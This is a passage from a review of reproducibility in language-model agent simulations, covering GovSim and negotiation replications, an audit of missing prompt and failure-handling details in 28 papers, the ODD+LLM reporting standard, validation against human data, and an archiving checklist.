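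In the rerun, adding the universalization prompt extended survival by 10 months for Llama 3 8B and 11 months for GPT-3.5, which agrees with the original. But the prompt gives the sustainable limit as a number as well as stating a moral principle, and *Reproducibility Study* (Silverio et al., 2026) found that the benefit came mainly from such numerical instructions. It also found that recent small models, including one with 14 billion parameters, could manage the resource sustainably. The claim about model size therefore partly reflected the models available in 2024.

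van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, largely reproduced the original results on model size. They also found that models trained for reasoning did better than general-purpose models of similar size. Together, the replications support the original measurements but suggest a narrower interpretation of them.

Researchers have also replicated studies of negotiation between agents. Garcia et al., in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness"*, found that a single agent could often match the results of several agents negotiating. A single-agent baseline is therefore useful for testing any claim that interaction produced an outcome. *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation Through Scoreable Games* describes another replication, which added more models to a published benchmark.

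### How much the papers leave out

To rebuild a study, a researcher needs to know exactly what the original program did. Downes and colleagues checked whether readers could learn this from 28 papers on language-model simulations and their linked materials. They scored each design choice 2 if the paper and materials fully specified it, 1 if the paper named it but left something important open, and 0 if readers had to guess.

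None of the 28 papers fully specified its main model call, the one that produces the agents' behavior. Of 306 scores for how the program builds prompts and processes answers, 236 (77%) were below 2. The published counts show that 133 items (43%) scored 0 and another 103 (34%) were partly determined, so not all of the 77% were missing.

The largest gaps concern what happens after the model answers. In 25 of the 27 papers where the item applied, readers could not find how often the program failed to get a usable answer, and in 23 of 27 they could not find the rule for retrying. Such failures may be harmless, as in the naming-game rebuild, where they affected only 0.4% of calls. But readers can't tell without the number, and a program that records failures as defections or orders of zero can change the result.

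One person did all the coding with a new scoring guide, and nobody measured whether a second coder would agree. The scores may also be too harsh on papers with public code. For example, Downes and colleagues treat the naming game's handling of unreadable answers as unspecified, although it could presumably be found in the released program. The 77% is therefore better evidence of how hard the information is to find than of how much is lost.

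Their proposed remedy is a reporting standard, also called ODD+LLM, that extends ODD, a widely used template for describing agent-based models. The additions cover the agent's architecture, its identity, the model settings, each type of model call and the validation of results. For each call, researchers record the prompt text and how the program inserts the history, reads the answer and handles failures. The program's own configuration file can serve as much of this record, which reduces the risk that the description and the code will differ.

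Downes and colleagues have not yet tested whether the standard helps people rebuild studies. A convincing test would give two groups the same study to rebuild, one with the ordinary paper and one with a completed ODD+LLM record, and compare their programs. Their own experiment shows why such a test is necessary. The original paper described the observer role in its main text, so the problem was whether readers would notice it.

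### Comparing the simulation with people

A simulation can produce the same result every time and still be a poor model of human behavior. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) examined how 35 papers tried to show that their simulations resembled people. Some compared their results with human data, while others relied on judges, familiar social patterns, earlier models or checks of internal consistency.

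Many papers relied only on subjective judgments of whether the agents seemed believable. Such judgments are weak evidence for a claim about a group, because a conversation can sound natural even if information spreads through the group much too quickly. Matching a familiar human pattern is also limited evidence unless researchers compare the size of the effect in agents and people. In one study that Larooij and Törnberg reviewed, agents followed earlier likes and dislikes of online comments, as people do, but the effect was stronger among agents.

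Larooij and Törnberg conclude that even the most rigorous papers in their review did not adequately show that their simulations were accurate enough for their intended purpose. The review excluded papers that did not try to model human behavior, so it does not show that studies of AI populations have the same fault.

Larooij and Törnberg describe a crisis in agent-based modeling, long before language models, in which researchers could almost never replicate published models and some findings turned out to be software bugs. Researchers could still inspect every rule that governed an agent in those models, whereas much of a language-model agent's behavior comes from billions of parameters that nobody can read as rules.

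### Why replications are scarce

The GovSim rerun shows how much work it can take to repeat even a well-documented study. GovSim's code was public, but its software dependencies were out of date and the setup files did not work until the original authors fixed them. Curvo and colleagues had about 70 hours of computing time on a national supercomputer and paid the fees for commercial models themselves. They left out several large models because of their computing requirements and the Claude models because of their cost. Repeating a study with a larger simulated world takes far more computing time and money.

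If a company retires the version of a commercial model used in a study, nobody outside the company can rerun the study exactly. The company may also change the system behind a model's name without telling users. If a later run then gives a different result, researchers can't tell whether the original finding was a fluke or the model has changed.

Some services provide a system fingerprint, a code that identifies the setup behind an answer. None of the 28 papers that Downes and colleagues reviewed reported one. They could not report one for their own rebuild either, because the service they used does not provide it.

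Researchers can reduce this problem by using a model with downloadable weights, at least for a second set of runs. They should save the exact weights and record their numerical precision, because people often compress models to run them on cheaper hardware. If the study needs a commercial model, they can save a small set of test prompts and how often the model gave each answer. For the naming game, these prompts could include the first move and the two mirror-image histories. A later team could repeat these tests in minutes before paying for a whole simulation. A clear difference in the answers would suggest that the model had changed, though matching answers would not prove that it was identical.

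### What to archive

Researchers should save the following when the study ends, because they may be unable to recover some of it later:

- **Model:** the exact version, provider and access dates, the system fingerprint if there is one, and the weights and numerical precision if the model is downloadable.
- **Settings:** temperature, other sampling settings, token limits and the seeds for every run.
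- **Prompts:** all templates, plus several complete prompts as the model received them, including some from the middle of a run.
- **Memory:** the rules for storing, retrieving, ordering, shortening and deleting entries, with all numerical values.
- **World:** the environment rules, starting conditions, order of turns and any live news or other outside data that entered the simulation.
- **Answer processing:** the code that reads answers, the rules for retries and failures, and the number of failures in each condition.
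- **Software:** the code, the version of every library, a configuration file for each condition, and a short example run with its expected output.
- **Runs:** raw model outputs and event logs from every run, including pilots, crashes and runs that the paper does not describe.
- **Analysis:** the scripts, scoring guides, judge prompts and human labels behind every reported number.
- **Model check:** a small set of test prompts, with the number of repetitions and the frequency of each answer.
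- **Cost:** computing time, hardware and model fees, so that another team can judge whether it can afford a replication.
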